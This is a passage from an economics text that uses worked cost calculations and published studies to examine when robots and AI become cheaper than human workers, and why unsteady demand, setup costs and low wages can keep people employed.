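Competition is the more general reason. Suppose ten firms each handle 100,000 parcels a year with 100 workers. One of them buys robots that halve the labour per parcel, lowers its price and triples its business to 300,000 parcels, so it now needs 150 workers. The lower price raises total demand by 10%, to 1.1 million parcels, which leaves the other nine firms with 800,000 parcels and 800 workers. The automating firm has added 50 jobs and its competitors have lost 100, so the industry has 950 workers instead of 1,000. Total demand would have had to rise by 15% to keep everyone employed. If all ten firms bought the robots, demand would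 have to double.

In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots increased output by 20 to 25% and employment by about 10% within four years, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found the same pattern among French manufacturers, but competitors lost so many jobs that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall. Firms that buy robots may already have been growing faster, which would make robots look better for employment than they are.

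A factory can automate without cutting jobs while driving a competitor out of business, so looking at either one alone gives a misleading picture of automation's effect on employment. Counting workers across a whole region avoids this problem. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a real loss, but most of the people in those places kept their jobs or found others.

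## When a machine costs less than a worker

The Spanish and French manufacturers that bought robots presumably expected them to save money. A firm can check this in advance by comparing the cost of making an item with a machine to the cost of making it with a worker. The hard part is converting the machine's large one-off cost into a cost per item.

### The calculation for one task

1. Add up everything the firm pays before the machine makes its first saleable item, including delivery, safety barriers, programming and testing. This is the installed cost.
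2. Spread the installed cost over the machine's life at the firm's cost of capital, which is the interest it pays lenders or could earn by investing the money elsewhere.
3. Add a year's upkeep, energy or compute, and the pay of anyone who attends the machine.
4. Divide the total by the number of good items the machine makes in a year.
5. Compare the result with the yearly cost of a worker divided by the number of good items the worker makes.

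The formula for the second step is the one banks use to set mortgage payments, where r is the interest rate and n is the machine's life in years:

yearly capital charge = installed cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A robot cell (a robot with its fencing, sensors and fixtures) might cost $200,000 installed and last eight years. At 8% interest, that comes to about $34,800 a year. Upkeep, including power and part of a technician's time, adds $20,000, for a total of $54,800. A worker who costs the employer $50,000 a year and makes 100,000 items costs 50 cents per item. If the cell works one shift at the same speed, its items cost 55 cents each, so the worker is cheaper. If it works two shifts, it replaces two workers and its items cost 27 cents each, or 37 cents if the second shift doubles the upkeep.

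The table gives the break-even point, which is the yearly cost per worker above which this cell is cheaper, with upkeep held at $20,000.

| Interest rate | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $49,700 | $24,900 | $16,600 |
| 8% | $54,800 | $27,400 | $18,300 |
| 15% | $64,600 | $32,300 | $21,500 |

Utilisation makes the largest difference. A second shift halves the break-even point, provided the firm can sell the extra output every year. Raising the interest rate from 8% to 15% lifts the capital charge to about $44,600, but the cell still costs much less than two workers at $50,000 each. At 4%, it costs slightly less than one worker.

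A worker costs more than the wage, because employers also pay for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. Li and colleagues use an official American ratio of about $1.45 in total cost per dollar of wages. A worker with a wage of $50,000 therefore costs about $72,500. At that cost, the cell would be cheaper on a single shift at any interest rate in the table.

Some firms skip this calculation and buy only machines that pay for themselves within, say, two years. They would reject the cell, which on two shifts saves $80,000 a year after upkeep and so takes two and a half years to pay back its $200,000. For a machine that lasts eight years, a two-year rule amounts to charging interest of about 48% a year. So a firm can turn down a machine that would save it a lot of money, and a competitor with a less demanding rule may buy it.

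### Why a cheaper robot helps less than expected

The robot itself is often a small part of the installed cost. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, broke down the cost of a typical spot-welding robot system in the American car industry. *Automation and the Future of Work* (Fornino and Manera, 2020), an economics paper with the same title as Benanav's book, reproduces the figures. They are in thousands of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and those for 2020 and 2025 are projections made in 2015.

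| | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2020 (projected) | 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and its software | 55 | 43 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Peripherals, such as barriers and sensors | 33 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Engineering, such as programming and installation | 81 | 62 | 46 | 39 | 33 |
| Project management | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 182 | 156 | 133 | 117 | 104 |

In 2014 the robot accounted for a quarter of the system's cost, and the rest came to $100,000. Between 2005 and 2014 the robot's price fell by 40%, but the whole system became only 27% cheaper. More of that saving came from engineering than from the robot.

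If the cost of the $200,000 cell breaks down like that of the 2014 system, the robot costs about $50,000. Halving the robot's price lowers the cell's yearly cost at 8% interest to about $50,450, still slightly more than one worker at $50,000. Halving the engineering cost instead lowers it to about $48,800, less than the worker. AI that can learn a task from a few demonstrations could therefore do more to spread robots than cheaper motors and arms.

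Much of the money spent on installation is also hard to recover. A firm can sell a used robot, but it can't get back what it paid an engineer to program the robot for one car door. Fornino and Manera calibrated an economic model to robot adoption in American manufacturing. In their model, a fall in the price of robots displaced relatively few workers, while cheaper installation or more productive robots displaced far more.

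### Computer vision before cheap general models

Software has installation costs too. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues made the first detailed estimate of how much these costs matter. They found 420 tasks in the American catalogue of occupations that a computer vision system might do, such as checking a tray for missing instruments. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then compared the estimated cost of building and running an equally accurate system for five years with the cost of the workers' time.

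Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that did all the checking would save around $14,000 a year. But they estimate that a typical system costs $1.765 million to engineer, plus about $243,000 a year to maintain. At their 5% discount rate, that comes to nearly $2.9 million over five years, before any spending on data or computing. A bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover that cost.

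Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks making up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. The share depended heavily on scale, and even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the entire economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%.

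These results are based on 2023 costs. Svanberg and colleagues applied the engineering cost from a single case study to every task. They also tried a "bare-bones" version in which data and computing were free and a small team did the engineering for $165,000, plus about $123,000 a year. The share worth automating rose only to 49%, because so much of the work was spread in small amounts across many firms.

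Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, later allowed firms to automate part of a task. Most of their 11% estimate for firms acting alone is partial automation. Only 2.4% of the pay is worth automating completely, because the last gains in accuracy cost so much. In one comparison, a system that sorts images into two categories replaces 80% of the labour. With four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size, it replaces 91%.

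Their conclusion that people will often keep part of a task depends heavily on each firm paying for its own system. When one system serves the whole economy, they find that firms would automate 99.6% of vision work, measured by pay, with 95.8% automated completely. Firms can afford the expensive last step of automating a task because thousands of them share the cost.

### What AI work costs now

Much of that sharing happens through general-purpose models, which the developer pays to train once and customers pay for each time they use them. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would entirely displace specialised ones, partly because firms would not share their private data. Their example was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs. But a firm can now often give a general model its catalogue when it uses the model, without training anything.

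A single attempt can cost very little. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on short tasks presented as images. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, was right 78% of the time, at an average cost of three cents for 20 attempts. At that rate, a bakery could submit 1,000 photographs a day, 300 days a year, for about $450. But 78% accuracy might be too low for the bakery, and photographs don't capture some useful information, such as the smell of the flour.

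The full cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts these into a simple rule, in which a firm uses AI when:

compute, including retries + (hours of review × hourly wage) < hours a person would need × hourly wage

If a clerk paid $30 an hour takes an hour to write a report, and an AI can produce it with $1 of compute and 12 minutes of the clerk's time for review, the AI's report costs $7. Making the compute free would save only $1 more, while halving the review time would save $3. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, warns that good performance and a low running cost don't guarantee a return.

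Retries can also make the advertised price misleading. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had AI agents write tasks for training other AI systems and counted the cost of rejected work. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the model. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, an attempt cost $2.23, but a usable task cost $11.88 because only about one attempt in five succeeded.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index allow a direct comparison between what AI costs and what people charge. Scale AI, which helped create the index, gives a median value of $200 per project. Mazeika and colleagues' full set of 240 projects was worth more than $140,000. The average was therefore roughly $580, higher than the median because of a few large projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an AI spending limit of $50 per project for most models and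 $150 for Claude Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8% of projects.

Freelancers would charge a client $58,000 for 100 average projects. The client could instead give them all to the AI first, at $150 each, pay $25 to have each result checked, and hire freelancers to redo the failures. At Fable 5's success rate, the total would be about $66,000, so using the AI would lose money. At the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2, the total would be about $51,500, a saving of 11%. The break-even success rate is 30%, which the newest model passed within the past year. This calculation assumes that both models spend the full $150 limit on every project and succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The client could also save money by giving the AI only the projects it is likely to complete.

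AI can also be cheaper than people at the start of a job and more expensive later. METR (2026) gave AI agents a problem from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Experienced human contestants need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents and estimated that people would have been better value above a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. The agents found some improvements cheaply and then ran out of ideas. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper AI alone would have saved little.

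In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raised the worry that AI developers are achieving longer time horizons by spending ever more on computing, so that an AI able to do a week's work might cost more than a person doing the same work. METR's public data are somewhat reassuring. When models succeed at tasks near the limit of their abilities, the computing typically costs around 3% of what a person would, and that ratio has not trended upward across successive models. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, so the average cost of finished work is higher, but computing costs would still have to rise a lot before they alone made AI more expensive than people.

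### The long tail of small tasks

A few tasks, such as driving and answering customers' questions, occupy millions of people. Many more tasks, known as the long tail, each occupy very few. Firms have a strong reason to automate the common tasks first, and automating the rest may never repay the cost of setting up a machine.

Setup costs can keep people in work that machines could technically do. A town might have 1,000 different odd jobs in its workshops, clinics and offices, each taking 50 hours a year and costing $1,500 in labour. If a special-purpose machine for one of them costs $20,000 to set up, nobody will buy it. At 8% interest, eight years of saved labour costs are worth only about $8,600 today, even if the machine costs nothing to run. The same is true of all 1,000 jobs, so 25 people still do them full-time.

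The usual reply is that a general-purpose machine spreads its cost over many tasks, but someone has to teach it each one. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year to own and run and can do 40 of the odd jobs, which take 2,000 hours a year and cost $60,000 in labour. If teaching it each job takes four hours at $30 an hour, the teaching costs $4,800 and the robot is clearly worth having. If each job takes 40 hours to teach, the teaching costs $48,000. The firm can still recover that over eight years if the jobs stay the same, but if they change every year, the robot costs $78,000 a year and people are cheaper.

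So the long tail protects people only while each new task needs substantial preparation, as is still common. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses the phrase "last mile" for the work of adapting a general system to one business. In an office, this can mean connecting the AI to old databases, deciding what it may see, and writing down rules that only one employee knows. AI can do part of this work itself, which is a reason to expect these costs to fall. For robots, distance also matters. One robot can do 40 small jobs in the same hospital, but it can't do 40 small jobs in 40 buildings across a town unless it travels between them or the owners are willing to wait.

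Svanberg and colleagues found that some vision tasks would justify a system costing more than $100 million, while others would not justify one costing $1,000. Because the range is so wide, costs must fall by a constant percentage, not a constant amount, to make the same additional share of work worth automating each time. In their simulations, people were still cheaper than machines for a few vision tasks in 2042, even when the cost of a system halved every year.

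Sharing a system between firms can speed up automation, but sellers have to find customers, who may distrust an outside supplier. In another simulation, Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the market each system serves grows by a fixed percentage every year. At 20% growth, significant automation came within a decade, while at 5% it took several decades. A general model that a firm can subscribe to in minutes removes some of that delay, but the firm still has to fit the model to its own tasks.

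### Low-wage countries

The same machine usually becomes cheaper than a worker later in a poorer country than in a richer one. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, attributes this to cheap labour and to costly loans, tariffs, scarce foreign currency, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers, which often make the machine more expensive to use. *Global Automation Atlas* allows for such differences by counting a task as exposed in a country only if the technology is good enough at its effective cost there.

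Comparing wages alone exaggerates the gap in labour costs between rich and poor countries. As Latham-Proença points out, an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle does, but also processes fewer accounts a year. The right measure is unit labour cost, the cost of labour for each item produced. In a country where a factory worker costs $8,000 a year and makes 50,000 items, half as many as the American worker in the robot-cell example, labour costs 16 cents an item. The $200,000 cell, running three shifts at 15% interest, makes items there for about 21.5 cents, so the worker is cheaper. In America, where interest is 8%, the cell is cheaper because it makes items for 18 cents on three shifts, against 50 cents for workers.

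Latham-Proença derives how long the poorer country would have to wait from how fast machines get cheaper:

lag in years = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is in the poorer country than in the richer one. If the disadvantage is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. Latham-Proença chose ten years as a central value, based mainly on how past technologies spread. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and poorer countries then used new technologies less intensively.

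The three-year halving time might suit software, but it is optimistic for robots. In the Boston Consulting Group's figures, the cost of a welding system fell by 27% in nine years. At that rate, the cost would halve in about 20 years, and a tenfold cost disadvantage would take around 66 years to overcome. The true time is shorter because of inflation and improvements in the robots, but physical work in poor countries could still last decades longer than desk work.

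Low wages alone don't prevent automation. China pays its factory workers much less than the United States does, yet it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. It has a large robot industry of its own and many engineers, so its cost disadvantage in using robots is presumably small.

Cheap labour also doesn't protect jobs from machines abroad. In the example, workers in the low-wage country make an item for 16 cents and the American cell makes one for 18. If the cell became 15% cheaper, its items would cost less than theirs before shipping costs, and the low-wage factory could lose its customers even if it never bought a robot. Latham-Proença's model leaves out trade, so it doesn't capture this risk.

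### When displaced workers accept lower pay

Automation can change wages, which this section has so far treated as fixed. If many firms replace people at once, those people compete for the remaining jobs and may accept less pay, which gives firms less reason to automate further. Fornino and Manera include this feedback in their model, where it reduces the number of jobs lost.

The feedback prevents new purchases more effectively than it reverses old ones. On two shifts at 8% interest, the robot cell saves money if each worker costs more than $27,400 a year. If displaced workers are willing to work for a total cost of $26,000 each, a firm that hasn't bought the cell will keep its people. But a firm that already owns one can't recover most of the $200,000 it spent, so it compares the cost of workers with only the $20,000 a year in upkeep. It would rehire two workers before the machine wears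 out only if they cost less than $10,000 each.

A legal minimum wage, unemployment benefits or the cost of living can also stop pay from falling further, and more automation then reduces employment instead. If machines keep getting cheaper, workers who compete with them directly must take repeated pay cuts to keep their jobs, which is how Barnett arrives at wages below subsistence.

Automation can also raise wages. If it makes a country richer and people spend the extra income on services that machines can't provide, employers in those services will raise pay to attract staff. Factories then have to match that pay to keep their remaining workers, and robots that were slightly too expensive become worth buying.

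## Why unsteady demand can keep people employed beside cheaper machines

A robot that runs two shifts is cheaper than two workers only if the firm can sell the robot's output every year, and many firms can't count on that. A parcel depot, for example, is busy in December and quiet in February. If it owns a machine, it pays for it in both months, but it can hire temporary workers for December alone.

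Suppose a firm needs one machine or one worker for every unit it makes in a day. A machine costs $60 a day, whether or not it is used. A worker costs $100, but only on days worked. Demand is spread evenly between 50 and 150 units a day. The first 50 machines run every day, so they are cheaper than workers. The firm needs the 90th only when demand is at least 90, which happens on 60% of days. Hiring a person on those days instead would cost an average of $60 a day, the same as the machine. Any further machine would be idle too often to pay for itself, so the firm stops at 90. On the 60% of days when demand is higher, it hires an average of 30 people, who make an average of 18 units a day over all days. Average demand is 100 units a day, so people do 18% of the work even though a machine costs 40% less per day than a worker.

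The general rule is to add machines until:

share of days on which the last machine runs = daily cost of a machine ÷ daily cost of a worker

Business schools teach this as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. The table applies the rule to cheaper machines.

| Machine's cost per day | Machines installed | Days on which the firm hires anyone | People on the busiest day | Share of work done by people |
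|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 90 | 60% | 60 | 18% |
| $40 | 110 | 40% | 40 | 8% |
| $20 | 130 | 20% | 20 | 2% |
| $10 | 140 | 10% | 10 | 0.5% |

With this pattern of demand, halving the cost of a machine cuts human work to a quarter of what it was. Steadier demand also reduces human work. If demand ranged only from 90 to 110 and a machine cost $60, people would do 3.6% of the work.

The cost of an idle machine also matters. If half of the $60 is power and upkeep that the firm saves on idle days, it installs 107 machines and people do only 9% of the work. *Volume flexibility and capacity investment under demand uncertainty* (2016) gives a related result from a more elaborate model, in which a firm that can cut production at no cost builds more capacity than one that must always run at full capacity. The difference grows with uncertainty.

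### Waiting before a purchase that is hard to undo

The firm in this example knows how often each level of demand will occur. A firm that doesn't know, and that can't resell the machine, has a further reason to keep people for now. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare buying in these conditions to exercising a financial option, because the firm gives up the chance to learn more before it commits.

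The $200,000 robot cell in the earlier example saves $80,000 a year after upkeep on two shifts. Suppose the firm has an eight-year contract, but there is a 50% chance that the customer will cancel after the first year. At 8% interest, the expected gain from buying the cell now is about $67,000. If the firm keeps the workers for a year and buys the cell only if the contract survives, the expected gain is about $100,000. The firm should therefore wait, even though buying now would also make money on average. If it could sell the cell for $175,000 after a cancellation, the expected gain from buying now would rise to about $148,000, and the firm would have no reason to wait.

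Waiting only postpones automation, though. Once the firm knows the contract will last, it buys the robots and the workers leave. People keep the work indefinitely only if demand goes on changing and the firm can't add and remove machines fast enough to match it.

### The model behind the argument

Fornino and Manera work out when this happens. They assume that robots and workers are perfect substitutes, so that a robot can do everything a worker does and a firm never needs a person to complement it. They chose this assumption as the worst case for workers. A firm's output is:

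output = z × (ΓL + (1 − Γ)uR)^θ

Here L is the number of workers, R the number of robots the firm owns, and u the fraction of them that it runs. The number z rises and falls with demand for the firm's product. Γ, between zero and one, sets how productive workers are relative to robots, so one robot replaces (1 − Γ)/Γ workers. The exponent θ is also between zero and one, so revenue grows more and more slowly as the firm expands, and the firm has a best size for each level of demand.

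If a worker costs w a year and a robot costs m a year to run, the saving per robot is:

Ω = w × (1 − Γ)/Γ − m

For a robot that replaces two workers at $50,000 each and costs $20,000 to run, Ω is $80,000.

The firm can hire and dismiss workers instantly and at no cost, but changing the number of robots it owns takes time and money. A firm that buys I robots in a year pays the list price for each, plus an adjustment cost of (ψ/2) × I², where a higher ψ means that robots are harder to install. The adjustment cost of installing ten robots in a year is therefore 100 times that of installing one. Selling robots carries the same kind of adjustment cost, since somebody has to dismantle the barriers and sensors.

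For each level of demand there is a full-automation threshold, the number of robots at which hiring even one worker stops being worthwhile:

R̄ = (1/(1 − Γ)) × (pzθΓ/w)^(1/(1 − θ))

where p is the price of the product. A firm with fewer robots than R̄ hires people to make up the difference. A firm with more hires nobody, and if demand is low enough it switches some robots off. The threshold moves by more than demand does. If θ is one half and the threshold is ten robots in a normal year, a 20% rise in z lifts it to 14.4. A firm with ten robots then hires about nine people to do the work of the missing 4.4. After a 20% fall, the threshold is 6.4 and the firm needs no workers at all.

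If a firm can change its number of robots at no cost, and robots save money over their lifetime, automation is complete however much demand fluctuates, because the firm buys and sells robots as it needs them. Automation is also complete if demand is certain, unless adjustment costs are so high that the firm finds it too expensive to keep replacing all the robots that wear out. When demand is uncertain and adjustment is costly, some firms will be short of robots and hire people. Human work then survives at any price of robots, including zero, provided that adjustment costs are large enough or demand has no upper limit.

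It may seem odd that free robots wouldn't replace everyone. The reason is a ceiling on the number of robots a firm wants to maintain:

R_max = (1/(δψ)) × (Ω/(r + δ) − price of a robot)

where r is the interest rate and δ the share of robots that wear out each year. The term Ω/(r + δ) is the present value of what one robot saves. With Ω at $80,000, interest at 8% and 12.5% of robots wearing out each year, it is about $390,000. One more robot is never worth more than this, even in a boom, because the firm could always hire people instead. But the cost of replacing worn-out robots keeps rising with the size of the fleet, so at some point another robot isn't worth it.

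The formula also shows why cheaper robots displace so few people in this model. If a robot's list price is $50,000 and the ceiling is ten robots, cutting that price to zero raises the ceiling only to 11.5, while cutting adjustment costs by a quarter raises it to 13.3.

The result for free robots is less surprising than it sounds, because the firm still pays to install them. It also depends on the squared term in the adjustment cost. In real factories, engineers can often copy a program from one robot to the next, so a bigger fleet may be cheaper to install per robot. Fornino and Manera also check a cost proportional to the number of robots and a fixed cost for every change, and people still keep some work if the cost is high enough. But a proportional cost works much like a higher price for robots, so that version of the result shows only that people keep some work when robots are expensive.

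### What the model implies for American factories

Fornino and Manera fitted the model to 13 American manufacturing industries. They set Γ in each industry to match its robots per worker in 2014, estimated the swings in demand from companies' accounts, and chose the adjustment cost that would explain the growth in robot use as prices fell between 2010 and 2014. In the car industry, the fitted adjustment cost is 3.3 times the price of the robots. The Boston Consulting Group's figures for welding robots, which they had not used in the fitting, give a ratio of about three.

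In Fornino and Manera's 2020 draft, a 70% fall in robot prices lowers manufacturing employment by only 0.11%. A 70% fall in adjustment costs lowers it by about 1%, and a 70% fall in workers' productivity relative to robots lowers it by about 20%. The losses are much larger when these changes happen together. In the version published in 2022, they estimate that one more robot per 1,000 employees reduces employment by between 0.01% and 0.12%, depending on why firms bought it. The top of that range is a little over half the 0.2 points that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated from local labour markets.

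These small losses are a poor guide to an economy full of capable robots. Factories in 2014 had so few robots that nearly every firm in the fitted model still depends on people. The model also assumes that robots can do all the work, so only adjustment costs or low productivity can explain slow adoption. Adoption was probably slow partly because robots at the time couldn't do many of the tasks at all, in which case the true adjustment costs are lower than the fitted ones.

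The model is more useful as a description of the jobs that survive. In a simulated firm, the number of robots changes slowly, while employment comes in short bursts and drops to zero whenever demand is low relative to the robots installed. When a large order comes in, the firm hires immediately and starts buying robots, because high demand tends to last for a while. It doesn't buy enough robots for the peak, since it expects demand to fall back. Fornino and Manera give Tesla's hiring in 2018 as an example.

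In this model, robots and employment therefore often rise together in the same firm, as they did among the Spanish manufacturers, even though the model's robots only replace people.

### Where dismissing people is difficult

People have this advantage only if a firm can send them home without pay. If the worker in the first example cost $100 every day of the year, the firm would always choose a machine at $60. In the published version of their paper, Fornino and Manera find that hiring and firing costs "unambiguously depress long-run employment".

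In an illustrative simulation in the draft, where the price of robots suddenly drops to zero, strict employment rules slow job losses for about ten years. After that, the country with flexible rules does better, losing about 80% of its original jobs while the country with strict rules automates almost completely. If the price falls gradually instead, firms under strict rules start cutting jobs earlier, to avoid the cost of dismissing many people at once.

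Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, found a similar pattern in data on 14 rich countries and 18 industries between 1993 and 2013. Countries with stricter rules on dismissing workers had more robots per worker, especially in industries with unpredictable output. After Finland tightened its rules in 2001, its most volatile industries gained more robots than the same industries in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which did not tighten theirs. Wages relative to the price of robots seem to have mattered more than regulation, and 14 countries is a small sample.

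Presidente explains his finding with a model in which robots are more flexible than people. Once a firm has paid for a robot, it can switch it off at almost no cost, but it has to go on paying an employee it can't dismiss. Fornino and Manera's firms can also switch robots off, but they can't get more of them quickly. So volatile demand favours temporary workers where firms can easily take them on, and robots where every new employee is a long commitment.

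Two studies of European firms fit this reading. Manera and Martina Uccioli examined labour reforms between 2000 and 2016. After countries substantially loosened their rules on temporary work, the share of innovating firms that concentrated on new production processes, which cut labour costs, fell by ten percentage points, and more firms introduced new products. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto followed about 10,450 Italian firms and found that those investing in automation also used flexible contracts more. This would be expected if automated firms keep temporary workers for peaks in demand, although firms that buy machines may differ from others in many ways.

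New firms face the most uncertain demand. *Flexible Production and Entry* argues that permissive labour laws help people start companies, because founders can use workers instead of equipment until they know whether customers will come.

### Warehouses and supermarkets

The consultancy 4flow compared two designs for a new warehouse, one with people on forklifts and one with driverless vehicles and automatic cranes. According to Supply Chain Movement's *Volatility affects the payback period of warehouse automation*, the automated design paid for itself in two and a half years in the best case. With volatile demand and costly stock shortages, it took up to six years. If the equipment lasts 15 years, even a six-year payback is a return of about 14% a year. In this single modelled warehouse, volatility made automation less attractive without making people cheaper.

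The American supermarket chain Kroger made a more expensive mistake with automated warehouses. In 2018 it formed a partnership with Ocado, a British company that runs an online supermarket and sells its warehouse technology to other grocers. Kroger originally committed to 20 automated warehouses, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. It had eight in November 2025, when it announced that it would close three and take a $2.6 billion charge. One of the three had opened only in June 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive. Kroger also had to pay Ocado $350 million, according to Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures*. A retailer that hires too many temporary pickers can reduce their number at a much lower cost.

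Kroger decided to send more online orders from its shops. Its interim chief executive, Ron Sargent, told investors that shops are closer to customers and that orders from them arrive sooner and cost less to deliver. According to Newsday, he saw better results from automated warehouses in some densely populated areas where many people order online. Kroger kept the other five warehouses open and, as Chain Store Age reports, plans to try cheaper automation inside busy shops.

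This is good evidence that a large automated site is hard to undo, but weaker evidence about volatility. Kroger seems to have built warehouses where there were too few orders, and a warehouse with steady but low demand would have lost money too. The closures were also expected to eliminate more than 1,000 jobs, so these automated warehouses still needed hundreds of workers each.

The same technology does better where demand is strong, because volatility is less of an obstacle when demand is generally rising. Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026) reports that weekly orders at Ocado's British supermarket grew 12.8%, to 554,000. In July 2026 Ocado Group (2026) announced a new warehouse for a European retailer that expects to use just over half of its capacity on opening. A growing retailer can accept the idle capacity because it should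 fill up as orders increase. At 12.8% a year, orders double in less than six years.

Amazon's seasonal hiring comes closest to the pattern in the first example. In 2014, when it had about 15,000 robots, the company announced 80,000 seasonal jobs in the United States for the end of the year. In 2025, when it had a million robots, it announced 250,000, although that figure includes some regular positions and Amazon had grown a great deal in between. The December peak is predictable, but machines bought to handle it would still sit idle in February.

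If a quarter of a million people all worked full-time for two months, they would supply about 42,000 years of work, or roughly 3% of what Amazon's 1.5 million employees do in a year.

### Sharing machines and storing goods

If a firm could rent robots by the day for less than the wage, it would have no reason to hire people for peaks in demand. Fornino and Manera acknowledge that firms often rent complex machines, but note that leases tend to carry penalties for ending early.

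How much renting helps depends on whether firms are busy at the same time. Suppose 100 firms like the one in the first example share their machines, and each firm's demand moves independently. Busy days at some firms then mostly offset quiet days at others, so total demand hardly changes. With machines at $60, people's share of the work falls from 18% to about 1.6%. In Fornino and Manera's model, individual firms have good and bad times but the economy as a whole is steady, so an efficient rental market would remove nearly all the human work.

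Sharing machines through a rental company doesn't help when all the customers need them in the same week. A machine that costs $60 a day, used or idle, costs $21,900 a year. If customers want it on only 40 days, the company must charge almost $550 a day to cover that, and a worker at $100 a day is far cheaper. To match the worker's price, the company must rent the machine out for at least 219 days a year.

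At present, the main obstacle to sharing robots is the cost of fitting them to each site, most of which recurs whenever a robot moves. Fornino and Manera suggest that flexibility in performing tasks might be an inherently human ability. Robots that learn a new job from a few demonstrations would challenge that idea, because they could pick apples in October and pack parcels in December, as some seasonal workers do now.

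The model leaves out storage, which is a simpler solution. The firm in the first example pays an average of $7,200 a day for its 90 machines and its temporary workers. If it could store what it makes, it could run 100 machines every day for $6,000 a day, build up stock on quiet days and sell it on busy ones. It would need no workers, and it would save money as long as storage cost less than $1,200 a day. Firms can do this with tinned tomatoes and car parts, but not with a taxi ride, a hot meal or a hospital bed. For some of those, the seller can smooth demand by making customers wait or by charging more at busy times, as airlines do.

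### Desk work and rented AI

For most desk work, the rental market already exists. A firm that runs an AI model over the internet pays only for what it uses, and can go from processing ten invoices an hour to 10,000 and back without buying or selling anything. It still has to connect the AI to its systems, but it pays for that once, whatever the volume. In the economic model, ψ is then close to zero, and unsteady demand gives the firm no reason to keep clerks.

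Automation shifts the problem of unsteady demand to the companies that own the computers. They can't add chips in an afternoon, and offices in the same part of the world are busy at the same hours. They can spread the load, because it is night in Asia when American offices are open and because some work can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold processing at half price to customers willing to wait up to a day for the results. When capacity still runs short, customers face delays or limits on use.

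People are poor substitutes for AI in those hours. An accountant may need a day for work that an AI model does in minutes, so a firm that can't get access at ten o'clock will probably try again at noon instead of hiring someone. A shortage that lasted for years would be different because it would also make AI more expensive on ordinary days.

### How much human work could survive

That leaves physical work whose output can't be stored and for which demand peaks at many firms at once. How much of this work people keep depends on how high and how frequent the peaks are, as well as on the cost of machines. The last case in the table is a firm that needs 100 units on most days but 300 on one day in 50, as a company that repairs storm damage might.

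| | Machine at $60 a day | Machine at $10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, demand between 50 and 150 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 100 such firms sharing machines | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Steady demand with rare large peaks | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Rare peaks in demand protect human work best. The extra 200 machines would be useful on only 2% of days, so hiring people at $100 a day just for the peaks remains cheaper until a machine costs less than $2 a day. If a third of the economy's work were like this, people would do a little over 1% of all work, enough to prevent full automation in the strict sense for a very long time.

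This work would not provide many people with a living. The storm company needs 200 people who know the job and can come at short notice, about seven days a year. At $100 a day, each earns around $730 a year from it. They could ask for more, but owning a machine costs $10 a day year-round, so the firm would rather own one than pay anyone over $500 a day. That limits each person's earnings from this work to about $3,650 a year, the annual cost of owning the machine. The same limit applies wherever people only fill in for machines that a firm has chosen not to buy, and it falls whenever machines get cheaper. A worker could earn more by filling in for several firms whose peaks come at different times, but a rented robot could do the same.

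## Whether enough machines can be built and paid for

A single firm can usually buy a robot at the going price, but if every employer tried to replace its workers at once, robots, chips and electricity would run short and cost more. While machines are scarce, their owners will use them where they are most profitable, and people will do the rest of the work. How long that lasts depends on how many machines the world needs and how fast it can make them.

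### A rough bill

About 3.6 billion people are in work, by the International Labour Organization's count. World income is around $120 trillion a year on the International Monetary Fund's figures, and the World Bank puts investment at roughly 26% of income. The world therefore spends about $31 trillion a year on everything it builds, from roads to laptops. Suppose that replacing one worker takes three purchases:

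- A robot that costs $30,000 installed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this price for a robot, on the grounds that a humanoid needs much the same parts as a car.
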